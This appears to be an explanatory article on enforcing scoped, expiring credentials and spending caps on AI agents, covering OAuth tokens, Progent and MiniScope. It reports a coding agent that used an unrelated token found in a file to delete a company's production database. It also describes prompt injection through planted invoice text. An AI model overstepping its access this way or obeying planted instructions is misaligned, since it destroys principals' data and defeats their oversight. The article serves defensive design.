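# Scoped, expiring credentials and spending caps as enforced limits on AI agents

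## What it takes to turn an instruction into an enforced limit

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and ordinary software carries out the decision, such as by reading a file or placing an order. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the online identity standards body OpenID Foundation, excludes chatbots that only produce text. The person or organization on whose behalf an agent acts is its *principal*, and what the principal has authorized the agent to do, for how long and with what resources, is its *mandate*. A principal can write the mandate down as an instruction and rely on the agent to follow it. The principal can also build the mandate into the systems the agent has to use, so that those systems refuse anything beyond it.

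Take a company that hires an agent to reconcile its third-quarter invoices, that is, to compare what suppliers billed with what the company ordered and paid, and to correct the ledger where the figures disagree. Some of the paperwork sits in an outside archive that charges for each document. The model costs money too, since its provider bills for every request (a *model call*). The company's accounts manager, who is in charge of the job, draws up this mandate:

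- The agent may read invoices issued from July to September.
- It may post corrections of up to $500 each.
- It may buy at most $200 of document retrieval in total.
- It may use at most $40 of model calls.
- It must stop on 31 October.

The manager could paste the list into the agent's prompt, the text the model receives before it starts work. The instruction "Spend no more than $200" then works only as long as the model interprets it as the manager meant it, keeps a correct running total and acts on that total. Or the manager could give the agent a prepaid card with $200 on it. The card issuer would decline any purchase that took the total above $200, however the model had interpreted the instruction. The card is an *enforced limit*, meaning that a system outside the agent's model checks each request and refuses any that would exceed the limit.

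In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) make the same contrast with a flight booking. A user can put credit card details into the agent's context and tell it to keep to a budget, but the agent then has everything it needs to overspend, so the budget depends on how reliable the model is and how well it resists attack. They prefer to leave the card with the booking service, which can enforce an explicit spending limit.

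Instructions can also be vague. A person who fills in a form or presses a button gives software an unambiguous input, as South observes, whereas a person who hands an agent a scanned invoice and a spoken request leaves it to work out how much authority it has been given. For example, an agent told to process third-quarter invoices must decide whether to include one dated 30 June that arrived on 2 July. A model might decide differently on different days. A server that filters by date of issue will always exclude the invoice, which is wrong if the manager meant date of arrival.

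Agents still need instructions, because an enforced limit only restricts which actions are possible and leaves the choice among them to the model. The card issuer sees the merchant and the amount, but cannot tell whether the agent needed the document. "Correct an entry only where the supplier's figure is plainly mistaken" is a sensible rule, but an accounting server cannot check whether the agent followed it.

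### Credentials and enforcement points

To act, the agent must present a *credential*, such as a password, a card number or an *access token*. An access token shows a service what its holder may do there. The *enforcement point* is the system that checks the request and can refuse it. For the invoice agent, that could be the accounting server, the card issuer, or a proxy, an intermediary that all the agent's traffic has to pass through.

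South and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which settles what that party may do. If the accounts manager lends the agent her own password to save time, the server authenticates her and gives the agent every right she has, for all years and any amount. The mandate still covers only July to September, but no machine has a record of that limit. In an example from South and colleagues, an agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with a physician's basic credentials, and the portal treats it as a physician with full capabilities and opens all patient records to it. South reports that services now often cannot distinguish an agent's actions from its user's, and recommends credentials that name both the agent and the party it acts for.

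Giving an agent a tool is also different from giving it permission. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, distinguishes tool availability, which shows what an agent can invoke, from authorization, which governs what it is allowed to do. For example, including a "post correction" function in the agent's toolkit does not set a $500 limit on the corrections it may post.

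### Least privilege and complete mediation

Computer scientists worked out how to confine programs long before any program contained a language model. The standard reference is a tutorial from 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, whose eight design principles teachers still put before students; Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, a set of course slides, simply reproduces the page. (Saltzer and Schroeder use "principal" for the entity that receives authorizations, which in the invoice case would be the agent. The older legal sense, the party for whom someone acts, is the one that matters here.)

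*Least privilege* is the principle that a program should hold only the authority its task needs. It limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs investigators must examine after a misuse. An invoice agent that can read only invoices from July to September cannot leak payroll data, no matter what mistakes it makes.

The principle of least privilege assumes that someone knows what the task needs. This is harder to know with an agent because, as Zhou and Zhang stress, the agent chooses among plans that call for different resources. It might resolve a disputed amount using the company's own purchase orders, or buy a delivery note from the archive. It might process the records on the company's machines, or send them to a hosted service, which discloses them to another firm. Whoever writes the mandate has to set the privileges before knowing which plan the agent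 will pick, so they will tend to grant enough for several. South accepts that authorizing a flexible agent in advance conflicts with least privilege.

*Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Suppose the accounting server looks up the agent's permission at nine and stores the result, and the manager withdraws the permission at noon. The agent can keep reading invoices until the server checks the permission again.

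A limit on a total, such as the $200 cap, works only if every purchase goes through the same counter. If the archive also takes orders by email and bills the company at the end of the month, the agent can spend $300 without any request failing. Zhou and Zhang add two complications particular to agents. One action can have effects in several tools and outside services, and an agent that receives no confirmation may retry an order that had already gone through.

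A third principle from the same list, fail-safe defaults, concerns what happens when a system's rules contain a mistake. A system can list what it permits and refuse the rest, or list what it forbids and allow the rest. A mistake in a list of permissions usually causes a refusal, and somebody complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows access that ordinary use may never reveal. Enforced limits in general can fail unnoticed in the same way. A card with a broken $200 cap behaves exactly like one with a working cap until the agent tries to spend the 201st dollar, so the only way to find out beforehand is to test it. Saltzer and Schroeder reported that penetration exercises on many general-purpose systems of their day had all shown that users could get information they had no authority to see.

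### The confused deputy

A program can pass every permission check and still use its access on behalf of someone who shouldn't have it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, kept statistics on its own use. The engineers had given it permission to write to any file in its home directory so that it could update the statistics file. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

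The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used its own authority to carry out the user's request. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler running with authority from two sources and having no way to keep them apart. Checking file names would not have fixed this, because the directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, some users might have had good reason to write there, and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. His remedy was the *capability*, a credential that both identifies one object and authorizes its use. The user hands over a capability for the output file, the compiler holds another for the statistics file, and neither capability grants access to the other file.

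The invoice agent is in much the same position. It holds the company's authority to post corrections, and it reads documents that suppliers wrote. Suppose a supplier adds a line to an invoice saying that the ledger understates the balance by $480 and asking the reader to fix it, and the agent posts the correction. The accounting server accepts the entry because the token is valid, the invoice is from the right quarter and the amount is under $500. Forty such invoices would move $19,200, because that clause of the mandate caps each correction but not their total.

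Hardy's remedy only partly applies to agents. In a compiler, a programmer can attach one capability to the line of code that writes statistics and another to the line that writes debugging output, but an agent has no such lines. Zhou and Zhang describe how an agent assembles its course of action at run time from text that mixes instructions with retrieved material. They hold that a retrieved document may inform a decision without granting any authority. This is the right rule, but the model processes both kinds of text together. An enforced limit caps what a document's supplier can gain if the model confuses the two, but it does not detect the confusion.

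### Bounded tasks and standing instructions

Every clause of the invoice mandate sets a limit: one quarter's documents, a sum of money, a date. The case for limiting AI work in this way owes a good deal to Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler described AI as a collection of services, each of which delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". He was arguing against the assumption that very capable AI must be a single agent with its own goals in the world.

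The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a wide range of final goals would lead an intelligent agent to the same intermediate ones, including staying in existence and acquiring resources. Drexler replies that this holds only for goals of indefinite scope and duration. A translation system's goal extends no further than the sentence it is translating, so any effort it put into its own survival would be wasted. But a goal can be unlimited even when its subject is narrow. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky's remark that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could be served by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. The words "best possible" set no limit, and neither does the instruction "Reconcile the invoices as accurately as possible", since an agent could always buy another document to check.

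Drexler expected the bounds to come largely from how developers set tasks and optimize systems for them, with cost pressure removing whatever the task did not need. That is a hypothesis about how the system works inside, and it may not hold for a general-purpose model set to work on a ledger. An enforced limit does not depend on that hypothesis. The most relevant part of the report is a shorter passage on control at a system's boundaries, where restricting information and resources constrains what the system can do regardless of how it works inside. Drexler also grants that no sharp line separates agents from other systems, and that people may well build adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making money. He thought such agents posed particularly difficult problems.

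A small change in wording removes the bounds. If "reconcile the third-quarter invoices" becomes "keep our invoices reconciled", the agent has a standing instruction. New invoices arrive every week, so the work never ends and 31 October is no longer a meaningful end date. A fixed $200 would run out, so the manager makes it $200 a month, or $2,400 a year until someone stops it. The change also gives the agent a reason to extend its own access. It gained nothing from a longer credential when the credential and the task ended together, but now an expired credential would block the task, and renewing it is part of doing the job well. Renewal is then an intermediate goal in Bostrom's sense, on a very small scale, and the agent needs no strange motives to pursue it.

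### Who checks, who counts, who can raise it

To understand how a limit described as "enforced" works, one has to know who checks it, who keeps the count, and who can raise or renew it.

A limit can be checked outside the agent and still depend on a number the agent supplies. A $500 cap on each correction can be checked without a record of past spending, because the request contains the amount. A *cumulative cap*, which limits the total of many actions, requires a running total. If the card issuer keeps that total, the agent's arithmetic doesn't matter, but a proxy may rely on the agent to report what it has spent so far. If two archives each keep a separate count against a $200 cap, the agent can spend $400 in total.

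The third question decides whom the limit binds. Here is the $200 clause under four arrangements.

| Where the limit sits | Who checks | Who keeps the count | Who can raise it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence in the prompt | The agent | The agent | The manager; in effect, the agent | Nobody |
| A script in a folder the agent can edit | The script | The script's log | The manager or the agent | The agent, until it edits the file |
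| A prepaid card on the manager's account | The card issuer | The card issuer | The manager | The agent |
| The same card, with increases subject to the finance director's consent | The card issuer | The card issuer | The manager and the director together | The agent and the manager |

A limit binds the agent only if the agent cannot change it, which depends on what else the agent can access. If the manager's password for the card account is saved in the browser the agent uses, the third arrangement is no better than the second.

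The manager is in a similar position one level up. If she can raise the cap with a click, $200 is only her current default. It still protects the company from an agent that overspends while she isn't watching, but not from her own impatience on 30 October, when the job is nearly done and the card is empty. Saltzer and Schroeder called the remedy separation of privilege. A lock requires two keys, held by different people or organizations, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it. They cite bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons as examples. The drawback is delay, since even a reasonable increase now has to wait for the director.

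Even then the two of them can agree to raise the limit, and the principal here is the company. Their glossary calls such arrangements hierarchical control, in which each authorization is governed by another, forming a tree. No limit lower in the tree restrains whoever holds the root. To bind the company itself, someone outside it must hold the power to raise the limit, as when a bank sets the credit limit on a business card and the customer can only ask for more.

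## Limiting what an agent may touch

The accounting server can enforce "invoices from July to September" only if it receives that clause in a form it can check. Most online services receive such clauses through OAuth (short for Open Authorization), a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out in *Overlaying Governance* that OAuth delegates access and leaves the authorization decision to the service. A token records the access the accounts manager agreed to give, while the accounting server still uses its own rules to decide what she may do herself.

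### How the invoice agent gets a token

An OAuth grant involves the manager, the agent's software, the accounting server and an *authorization server*, which issues tokens. It goes like this:

1. **Request.** The agent's software sends the manager's browser to the authorization server with a list of the scopes it wants. A *scope* is a short text label for a set of resources and operations, such as `invoices.read`.
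2. **Consent.** The manager logs in to the authorization server, which shows her the requested scopes and asks whether she agrees. The agent never receives her password.
3. **Issue.** The authorization server sends the browser back with a short-lived code, and the agent's software exchanges the code for an access token. OAuth 2.1, the current revision, also makes the software prove that it is the program that started the request, so that nobody can intercept the code and use it.
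4. **Presentation.** The software attaches the token to each request it sends to the accounting server.
5. **Check.** The accounting server verifies the token, compares the request with the token's scopes, and refuses anything they don't cover.

The manager decides at step 2, and the server can refuse requests only at step 5. If she agrees to a broad label, the server will enforce it as written, because it has no record of what she had in mind.

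### Inside the token

Many services use a format called JSON Web Token, a list of named statements (*claims*) signed by the authorization server. Anyone who holds the token can read it, but changing a single character invalidates the signature. The invoice agent's token might contain the claims below, though real tokens usually have web addresses for the issuer and audience and expire much sooner.

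| Claim | Value | What the accounting server does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (`iss`) | The company's authorization server | Uses that server's public key to verify the signature |
| Subject (`sub`) | The accounts manager | Allows nothing she couldn't do herself |
| Audience (`aud`) | The accounting server | Rejects tokens meant for another service |
| Scope (`scope`) | `invoices.read corrections.write` | Rejects operations outside these labels |
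| Expiry (`exp`) | End of 31 October | Rejects the token after that time |
| Key binding (`cnf`) | Fingerprint of the agent's public key | Demands proof that the sender has the matching private key |

The token's audience, the service it is intended for, matters because the agent deals with several services. Without an audience restriction, a malicious document archive could take a token the agent presented there and use it at the accounting server.

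*Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes the typical access token as a *bearer token*, which works for whoever possesses it. If the agent's software writes such a token into a log file, anyone who can open the log can read the company's invoices until the token expires. Key binding, used in an OAuth extension called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), prevents this. Before it requests a token, the agent's software generates a private key, which it keeps, and a public key, whose fingerprint the authorization server puts in the token. For every request, the software uses the private key to sign a short statement containing the address it is calling, the type of request and the time. The accounting server checks the signature with the public key, and checks that key against the fingerprint. Someone who has copied the token from the log can't produce the signature without the private key.

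Key binding doesn't prevent confused deputy attacks. If the agent follows an instruction planted in an invoice, its software still signs the request with the right private key. Key binding also offers no protection against token theft if the private key is stored in the same folder as the token.

The token in the table shows whose access the agent is using, but very little about the delegation itself. In January 2025, South and colleagues made an early proposal specifically for agents, which uses three tokens. A user ID token, the kind ordinary logins already use, describes the manager. An agent ID token describes the agent and may list its known limitations. The manager then signs a *delegation token*, which refers to the other two, for example by their fingerprints, so a service can verify which manager authorized which agent. The delegation token also specifies when the delegation ends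 or how to check whether it has been revoked. Limits on scope are optional in this design, and South and colleagues acknowledge that these are hard to write for software that can do so many different things.

### Why scope labels are too coarse

The scope `corrections.write` specifies no amount or date, so the accounting server treats a $40 correction to an August invoice and a $40,000 correction to one from three years ago as the same use of the scope. *Beyond OAuth* explains that a scope covers an operator, such as "initiate a transfer", while a user's task calls for an operation, which is the operator together with its operands, such as the account, recipient, and amount.

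The company could define finer labels, such as `corrections.write.2026q3.under500`. That would work for one mandate, but covering every combination of 20 quarters, 50 suppliers and 10 amounts would take 10,000 labels. Ibrahim and Li add that an agent can come up with actions nobody listed when defining the scopes, and that a token's contents stay fixed once the authorization server issues it.

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, specify an alternative, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 9396. It adds a parameter called `authorization_details` that carries structured data in place of labels. The first two clauses of the invoice mandate could look like this:

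```json
[
  {
    "type": "invoice_access",
    "actions": ["read"],
    "issued_from": "2026-07-01",
    "issued_to": "2026-09-30"
  },
  {
    "type": "ledger_correction",
    "actions": ["post"],
    "issued_from": "2026-07-01",
    "issued_to": "2026-09-30",
    "max_amount": {"currency": "USD", "value": "500.00"}
  }
]
```

Every object must have a `type`, which determines what other fields it can contain. The standard defines some common fields, including `actions`, `locations` for the servers concerned and `identifier` for a particular resource. The company has to define the rest, in this case the dates and the maximum amount. Protocol Explorer's *OAuth 2.0 — Rich Authorization Requests (RAR)* follows an example 250-euro payment through the whole grant. The authorization server embeds the approved details in the token, and the payments service allows only that exact payment.

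The $200 retrieval budget would fit into the same format, but writing the number into a token doesn't make anyone keep a running total.

### Why a server must refuse what it does not understand

RFC 9396 requires an authorization server to return an error if a request contains an unknown type or an unknown field. Suppose the server supports the type `invoice_access` but not the field `issued_to`. If it ignored the field and processed the rest, the agent would get every invoice from July onwards, including October's, which is more than the manager approved. Ignoring a field that grants a permission would only reduce the agent's access, but the server has no way to distinguish an unknown permission from an unknown restriction, so it has to refuse the request.

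The accounting server is a weaker point. Under the JSON Web Token standard, software ignores any claim it doesn't understand unless the application requires otherwise. An accounting server that predates Rich Authorization Requests will therefore ignore `authorization_details` and use `scope`. If the token also contains `invoices.read`, perhaps for compatibility, the server releases every invoice without an error. An old server may also ignore key binding and accept a key-bound token as an ordinary bearer token. If the authorization server leaves the broad scope out of the token, an outdated server finds nothing it recognizes and refuses the request.

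Companies also need to agree on the vocabulary. In *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, a draft from June, Zehavi (2026) notes that RFC 9396 gives programs no way to find out which types a server accepts, so developers settle this privately. Zehavi proposes machine-readable descriptions and an error message listing the missing details.

### How far the Model Context Protocol goes

Agents increasingly use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside software and data. South says that MCP originally had no authentication and that the community later settled on OAuth 2.1. Ibrahim and Li observe that this made the token exchange more secure but did not change delegation or scoping.

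*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) quotes the protocol's 2026 rules on scopes, which recommend that an agent start with minimal scopes and request more as needed. They also require servers to "account for scope hierarchies", so that a token with a broad scope satisfies a request that needs only a narrower one. Both rules concern scope labels, so they can establish that `ledger.all` includes `invoices.read`, but a $500 limit on corrections is up to whoever builds the server.

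Another gap arises after the agent authenticates to the MCP server, when that server makes its own request to the accounting system. As of October 2025, according to South, the protocol had not fully standardized how the MCP server should authenticate for this second request. Developers often wrote their own solution. If that solution uses one powerful company-wide credential, the accounting system checks that credential and never receives the agent's narrow token.

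### How a correct policy gets lost in translation

Zhou and Zhang describe how a restriction can disappear while every component works correctly. A user allows an agent to send one summary, *S*, to Alice. The system correctly records the recipient and content in a structured policy. It then issues a credential for the mail service that carries only a generic permission to send mail. The mail service validates the credential and lets the agent send anything to anyone. Stricter validation would not help, because the credential does not contain the restrictions. Either the mail service has to check them separately, or another system has to enforce them before the request arrives.

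Zhou and Zhang express what went wrong as a condition that any implementation should satisfy:

α(𝓔(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

- *P* is the approved policy, "send *S* to Alice".
- *M(P)* is what the system builds to implement the policy: its credentials and enforcement rules. Here it is the permission to send mail.
- *𝓔(M(P))* is the set of all effects those controls allow, whether or not the agent ever causes them. Here it contains every email the agent could send.
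- *α* translates those effects from technical form into the policy's vocabulary. A call to the mail service with a particular address and attachment becomes "send *S* to Bob".
- *⟦P⟧* is the set of effects the policy permits.
- *⊆* means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right.

The controls allow an email to Bob but the policy does not, so the condition fails even if the agent never writes to Bob. Controls that are stricter than the policy satisfy the condition, but they block some permitted work.

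Much depends on α. Suppose the company's rule accepts any correction whose `amount` field is at most 500, and the ledger has a separate `currency` field. A correction of 500 pounds passes, though it is worth more than $500. If α also omits the currency, it translates the correction as "500 dollars" and the condition appears to hold. Zhou and Zhang say that a machine can verify the condition if the policy and tool descriptions are written in a simple enough formal language, α never leaves out a possible effect, and the agent has no unmonitored route to the outside. For a cumulative cap, the two sets must contain whole histories of actions, because purchases that are each within the cap can together exceed it.

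One proposal is to give each tool an *effect contract*, which lists the resources the tool may access, the data it may send, the recipients, and the changes it may make. Somebody would have to keep these lists up to date, because a tool's effects can change even if its name and inputs stay the same. For example, a tool might begin forwarding documents to an outside service.

Errors can also occur earlier, when the manager's words are translated into the policy *P*. South and colleagues suggest that a language model draft the formal rules and the user review them. In their example, a user grants access to the directories of "projectAlpha" but not to its financial folders, and the model writes a rule that denies `financials2023`. If that rule allows everything else in the project directory, the agent could open a folder of 2024 accounts. South and colleagues leave it to future work to test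 how reliably models make such translations.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page identifies the agent as Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent's task concerned only the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The founder, Crane, reported the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single call to Railway, the company's hosting provider, removed both the live data and the backups stored on the same volume.

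An AI agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token that would allow this, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and deleted the volume in nine seconds. According to a summary on bubbles.town, someone had created the token to add and remove custom web domains, but it could also delete any production volume.

Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Railway's explanation, in which the company confirms that its API ran such deletions immediately, with no way to undo them. Railway has since changed this. The token clearly allowed the deletion, since it went through. Why the agent deleted the data is less certain, because Crane's account relies partly on an explanation the agent wrote afterwards.

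A token limited to domains or to staging would have prevented the deletion. A key-bound token would have been useless to the agent if the private key was stored where the agent couldn't read it. Nobody had given the agent the token it used, but in practice its authority included every credential in every file it could open. Limiting the invoice agent's token would likewise achieve little if the finance director's token were in the same shared folder.

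### Checking every call and its arguments

If a service's tokens allow too much, the company can put its own check between the agent and its tools. Developers have to add this check themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit, found that all three by default control which tools an agent gets, but none authorizes each call with its actual arguments before running it.

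*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that limits which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. A Progent policy is a list of rules, such as "allow `post_correction` when the amount is at most 500 and the currency is USD". Ordinary software checks each call against the list. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. By default, the agent receives an error message explaining why a call was blocked, so it can try something else.

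Writing a policy by hand for every task would take too long, so a language model drafts one from the user's request, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have tampered with. The policy may need to change later. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in an email. These require reading other messages and posting a summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, neither of which the initial policy allows. After each tool call, a model judges whether the policy might need updating, without seeing what the tool returned. If so, the model sees the result and drafts a new policy.

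An attacker may have influenced that draft, since one of the messages could contain an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Progent therefore uses an *SMT solver*, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, to check whether the new policy allows any call that the old one did not. If it allows none, Progent applies the new policy automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval from a person or a preset rule. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can shrink but not grow, a property Shi and colleagues call *monotonic confinement*.

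The May 2026 version of Progent was tested on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data the agent reads. Without a defense, 39.9% of attacks succeeded. With Progent, 1.0% did. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it.

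These low rates show how well GPT-4o judged what each task needed, but they don't measure the solver's guarantee. Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user, so the solver never caused a refusal. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, but the experiment assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject a malicious address. Shi and colleagues also left out two travel tasks in which the attacker steers the agent to a different legitimate hotel, because such attacks stay within the permissions the task requires.

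This approach requires extra model calls and some interruptions. After each tool call, the model has to consider an update and sometimes write one. Only 6% of the updates in the AgentDojo tests were expansions that would need approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which examined an earlier version, objects that the guarantees are only as good as the policies, and that people make mistakes writing them. It also warns that planted text in a tool's results could lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules. The solver prevents this from happening silently, but the risk remains wherever someone approves expansions without reading them.

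Progent would enforce only part of the invoice mandate. It can check the $500 limit, but its rules apply to a call's arguments, and a call like `read_invoice("INV-2291")` contains no date, so the accounting server still has to check the invoice's date. The rules also apply to each call separately, so they would not stop the supplier with forty $480 corrections. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, name limits on the combined effect of many actions as one of the field's main unresolved gaps.

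Progent must also intercept a call to block it. Users can run it as a proxy without altering the agent, but the proxy doesn't cover tools built into the agent. An agent with a built-in command line could still send a request like the one that reached Railway. Developers can cover these tools by building Progent into the agent's code.

### Keeping the secret away from the agent

A company can also let an agent use a service without giving it the credentials. The agent sends its request to an intermediary, which decides whether to allow it and, if so, attaches the credential and passes the request on. Since the agent never holds the credential, the agent can't leak it or use it for something else.

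Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) designed such an intermediary, *MiniScope*. They wanted to avoid both policies that only security experts can write and confinement by a language model, which gives no rigorous guarantee. According to Zhou and Zhang's summary, MiniScope selects permissions that cover the agent's proposed plan, then handles the session's requests without exposing any reusable credential to the agent. If the user revokes an authorization, MiniScope also invalidates the session tokens that depend on it.

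MiniScope selects the permissions with an *integer program*, a calculation that finds the cheapest combination of yes-or-no choices. Suppose the invoice agent plans to read invoices and purchase orders, and the accounting service offers three scopes. With invented costs that stand for how much each one exposes:

| Scope | Covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| `invoices.read` | Invoices | 2 |
| `orders.read` | Purchase orders | 2 |
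| `ledger.read` | Invoices, purchase orders and payroll | 7 |

Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ be 1 if the system grants the scope in the corresponding row and 0 if it doesn't. The program minimizes 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + 7*x*₃, subject to *x*₁ + *x*₃ ≥ 1, so that at least one granted scope covers the invoices, and *x*₂ + *x*₃ ≥ 1, so that at least one covers the purchase orders. The solution is to grant the two narrow scopes, for a total weight of 4. If `ledger.read` had a weight of 3, the program would have chosen it instead, which would have granted access to payroll.

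The result is therefore sensible only if the costs are. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether there is always a single best answer. Two sets of permissions can both be minimal without either containing the other. One might expose old invoices and the other bank details, and a company may well care which it exposes.

SUDP, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, ties the credential to a specific action. The user approves a standardized description of an operation, and a custodian that holds the credentials carries out only the operation that matches it. In the mail example, this would preserve the "to Alice" if the description includes the recipient.

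Any intermediary collects secrets in one place, so a break-in there exposes every service it connects to. It is also limited by the permissions each service lets it set. If a hosting provider only issues tokens that can do everything, the intermediary has to hold one of those and filter the requests itself. The arrangement also assumes that the agent can't find other credentials. Even with a perfect intermediary, PocketOS could still have lost its database through the token in the forgotten file.

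### When nobody knows in advance what the task needs

All of these mechanisms require someone to decide what the agent may do before it has chosen a plan. The invoice agent might discover in its second week that a disputed price depends on a contract in the legal department's files, which the mandate does not cover. The work stops if the manager has granted too little access, but if she grants everything the agent might need, the limits restrict very little.

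Whether a user's request is enough to work out an agent's permissions depends on the task. It was mostly enough in the Progent tests, where a policy drafted from the request alone, with no later changes, cut successful attacks from 39.9% to 2.5% without much harm to the agents' legitimate work. Those tasks were everyday errands, however, and allowing updates to the policy still improved both security and the number of tasks completed. A month of reconciling accounts would probably require more permissions that couldn't be predicted from the request.

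Zhou and Zhang propose granting permissions in stages, arguing that finding out what a task requires often takes less access than doing it. The manager could first let the agent list the third-quarter invoices and compare the totals with the purchase orders, without permission to post or buy anything. If the agent reported that 11 invoices didn't match and that 3 of them depended on a contract, she could then grant access to that one contract. Each stage takes some of her time, and South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which users who receive too many requests approve them without a proper review.

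The agent can also look for a way of doing the job that fits the permissions it already has. Zhou and Zhang write this as choosing a plan π such that

π ∈ Π_q(g) and A(π) ⊆ G

Here *g* is the goal, *q* is the quality the user requires, and Π_q(g) is the set of plans that reach the goal at that quality. *A(π)* is the set of permissions plan π needs, and *G* is the set the agent currently has. The agent might settle a disputed delivery from the company's own warehouse records, which it can already read, without using the legal files. MiniScope, by contrast, finds a small set of permissions for the plan it receives. If that plan sends the whole ledger to an outside analysis service, even the smallest set includes permission to send the ledger.

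Which plans are acceptable depends heavily on *q*. If the manager asks for 95% of the invoices to match, several plans may fit the grant. If she asks for the most accurate reconciliation possible, perhaps only the plan with the widest access will do, and the agent will have good reason to request it. When no plan fits, Zhou and Zhang suggest that the system propose a specific change to the grant, offer a more modest result, or ask the user to clarify. When plans are hard to rank, such as when one reads sensitive files inside the company and another sends less sensitive files outside it, they recommend showing the user both plans and what each would expose.

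The agent making the plan is the one the limits are meant to contain, so it may overlook a plan that needs little access or overstate its need for one that requires more. As long as *G* is enforced outside the model, a badly chosen plan leads to a refusal and some lost time. If the agent exaggerates its need for more access, the manager has to judge the request based on what the agent tells her.

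## Limiting how long a credential works

Even a token with the right scope can keep working after the manager cancels the job. Suppose she finds on 5 October that the agent is posting corrections to the wrong supplier's account, and she withdraws its access. The agent's token expires at the end of 31 October. If the accounting server checks only the token, the agent can keep posting to the account for another 26 days.

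### The expiry claim

A token may still work briefly after the time in its `exp` claim. The JSON Web Token standard lets servers allow some leeway, usually no more than a few minutes, because clocks on different machines can differ. With 60 seconds of leeway, a 300-second token works for up to 360 seconds.

The expiry claim is also optional. In *Why does VerifyJWT return success*, a thread on the software company Apigee's support forum, a developer asks why a token with no expiry claim passed verification. It passed because the standard doesn't require one. A company that relies on expiry therefore has to configure its servers to refuse tokens without an expiry claim.

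### Checking the token or asking the issuer

The accounting server can check a *self-contained token* without contacting any other server. But the authorization server might not issue the same token today, even if the token's signature is valid and it hasn't expired.

To find that out, the accounting server has to ask the authorization server. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) specifies a method in which the accounting server sends the token and the authorization server replies with a field called `active`. A value of "true" generally means that the authorization server issued the token, that the token has not expired and that nobody has *revoked* it (ended it before its expiry date).

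According to TryMellon's *Token introspection (RFC 7662)*, the documentation of a login service, introspection adds about 50 milliseconds per check, while a local check adds almost nothing. If the invoice agent sends 28,800 requests one after another during an eight-hour job, introspecting each of them adds 24 minutes. The authorization server also has to answer 28,800 queries. If the authorization server goes down, the accounting server can't approve anything. AARC, a collaboration on access systems for research, calls this a single point of failure. A server that checks tokens locally needs the issuer only occasionally, to update its copy of the public keys.

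The accounting server can reduce the load by caching each answer for, say, 30 seconds, but a revoked token then works for up to 30 seconds more. Richer leaves the duration to the designers, who can turn off caching where the data is highly sensitive. *Revoking Access*, a guide on oauth.com, suggests that the authorization server could instead send other servers a list of revoked tokens to check locally. But the list takes time to arrive, and some servers will have it before others.

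TryMellon recommends checking tokens locally for ordinary reads and using introspection for payments and administrative actions. Under that rule, the invoice agent could keep reading invoices for a while after the manager revoked its access, but its next attempt to correct one would fail.

### How much an agent can do after revocation

Take a self-contained token that works for *L* seconds. If the manager revokes it *t* seconds after issue, and the accounting server doesn't find out, the token works for another *L* − *t* seconds. The worst case is revocation immediately after issue, which leaves the full *L*. If revocation is equally likely at every moment of the token's life, the average is

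(1/*L*) ∫₀ᴸ (*L* − *t*) d*t* = *L*/2

A 300-second token works for up to 300 seconds after revocation, and for 150 on average if the agent's software waits for each token to expire before getting the next. If the software instead replaces each token after 240 seconds to avoid failed requests, the newest token always has between 60 and 300 seconds left, and the average rises to 180.

Time matters less than what the agent does with it. If the accounting server accepts *r* actions per second and each can do at most *d* dollars of damage, the total damage after revocation is at most

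*D* = *r* × *L* × *d*

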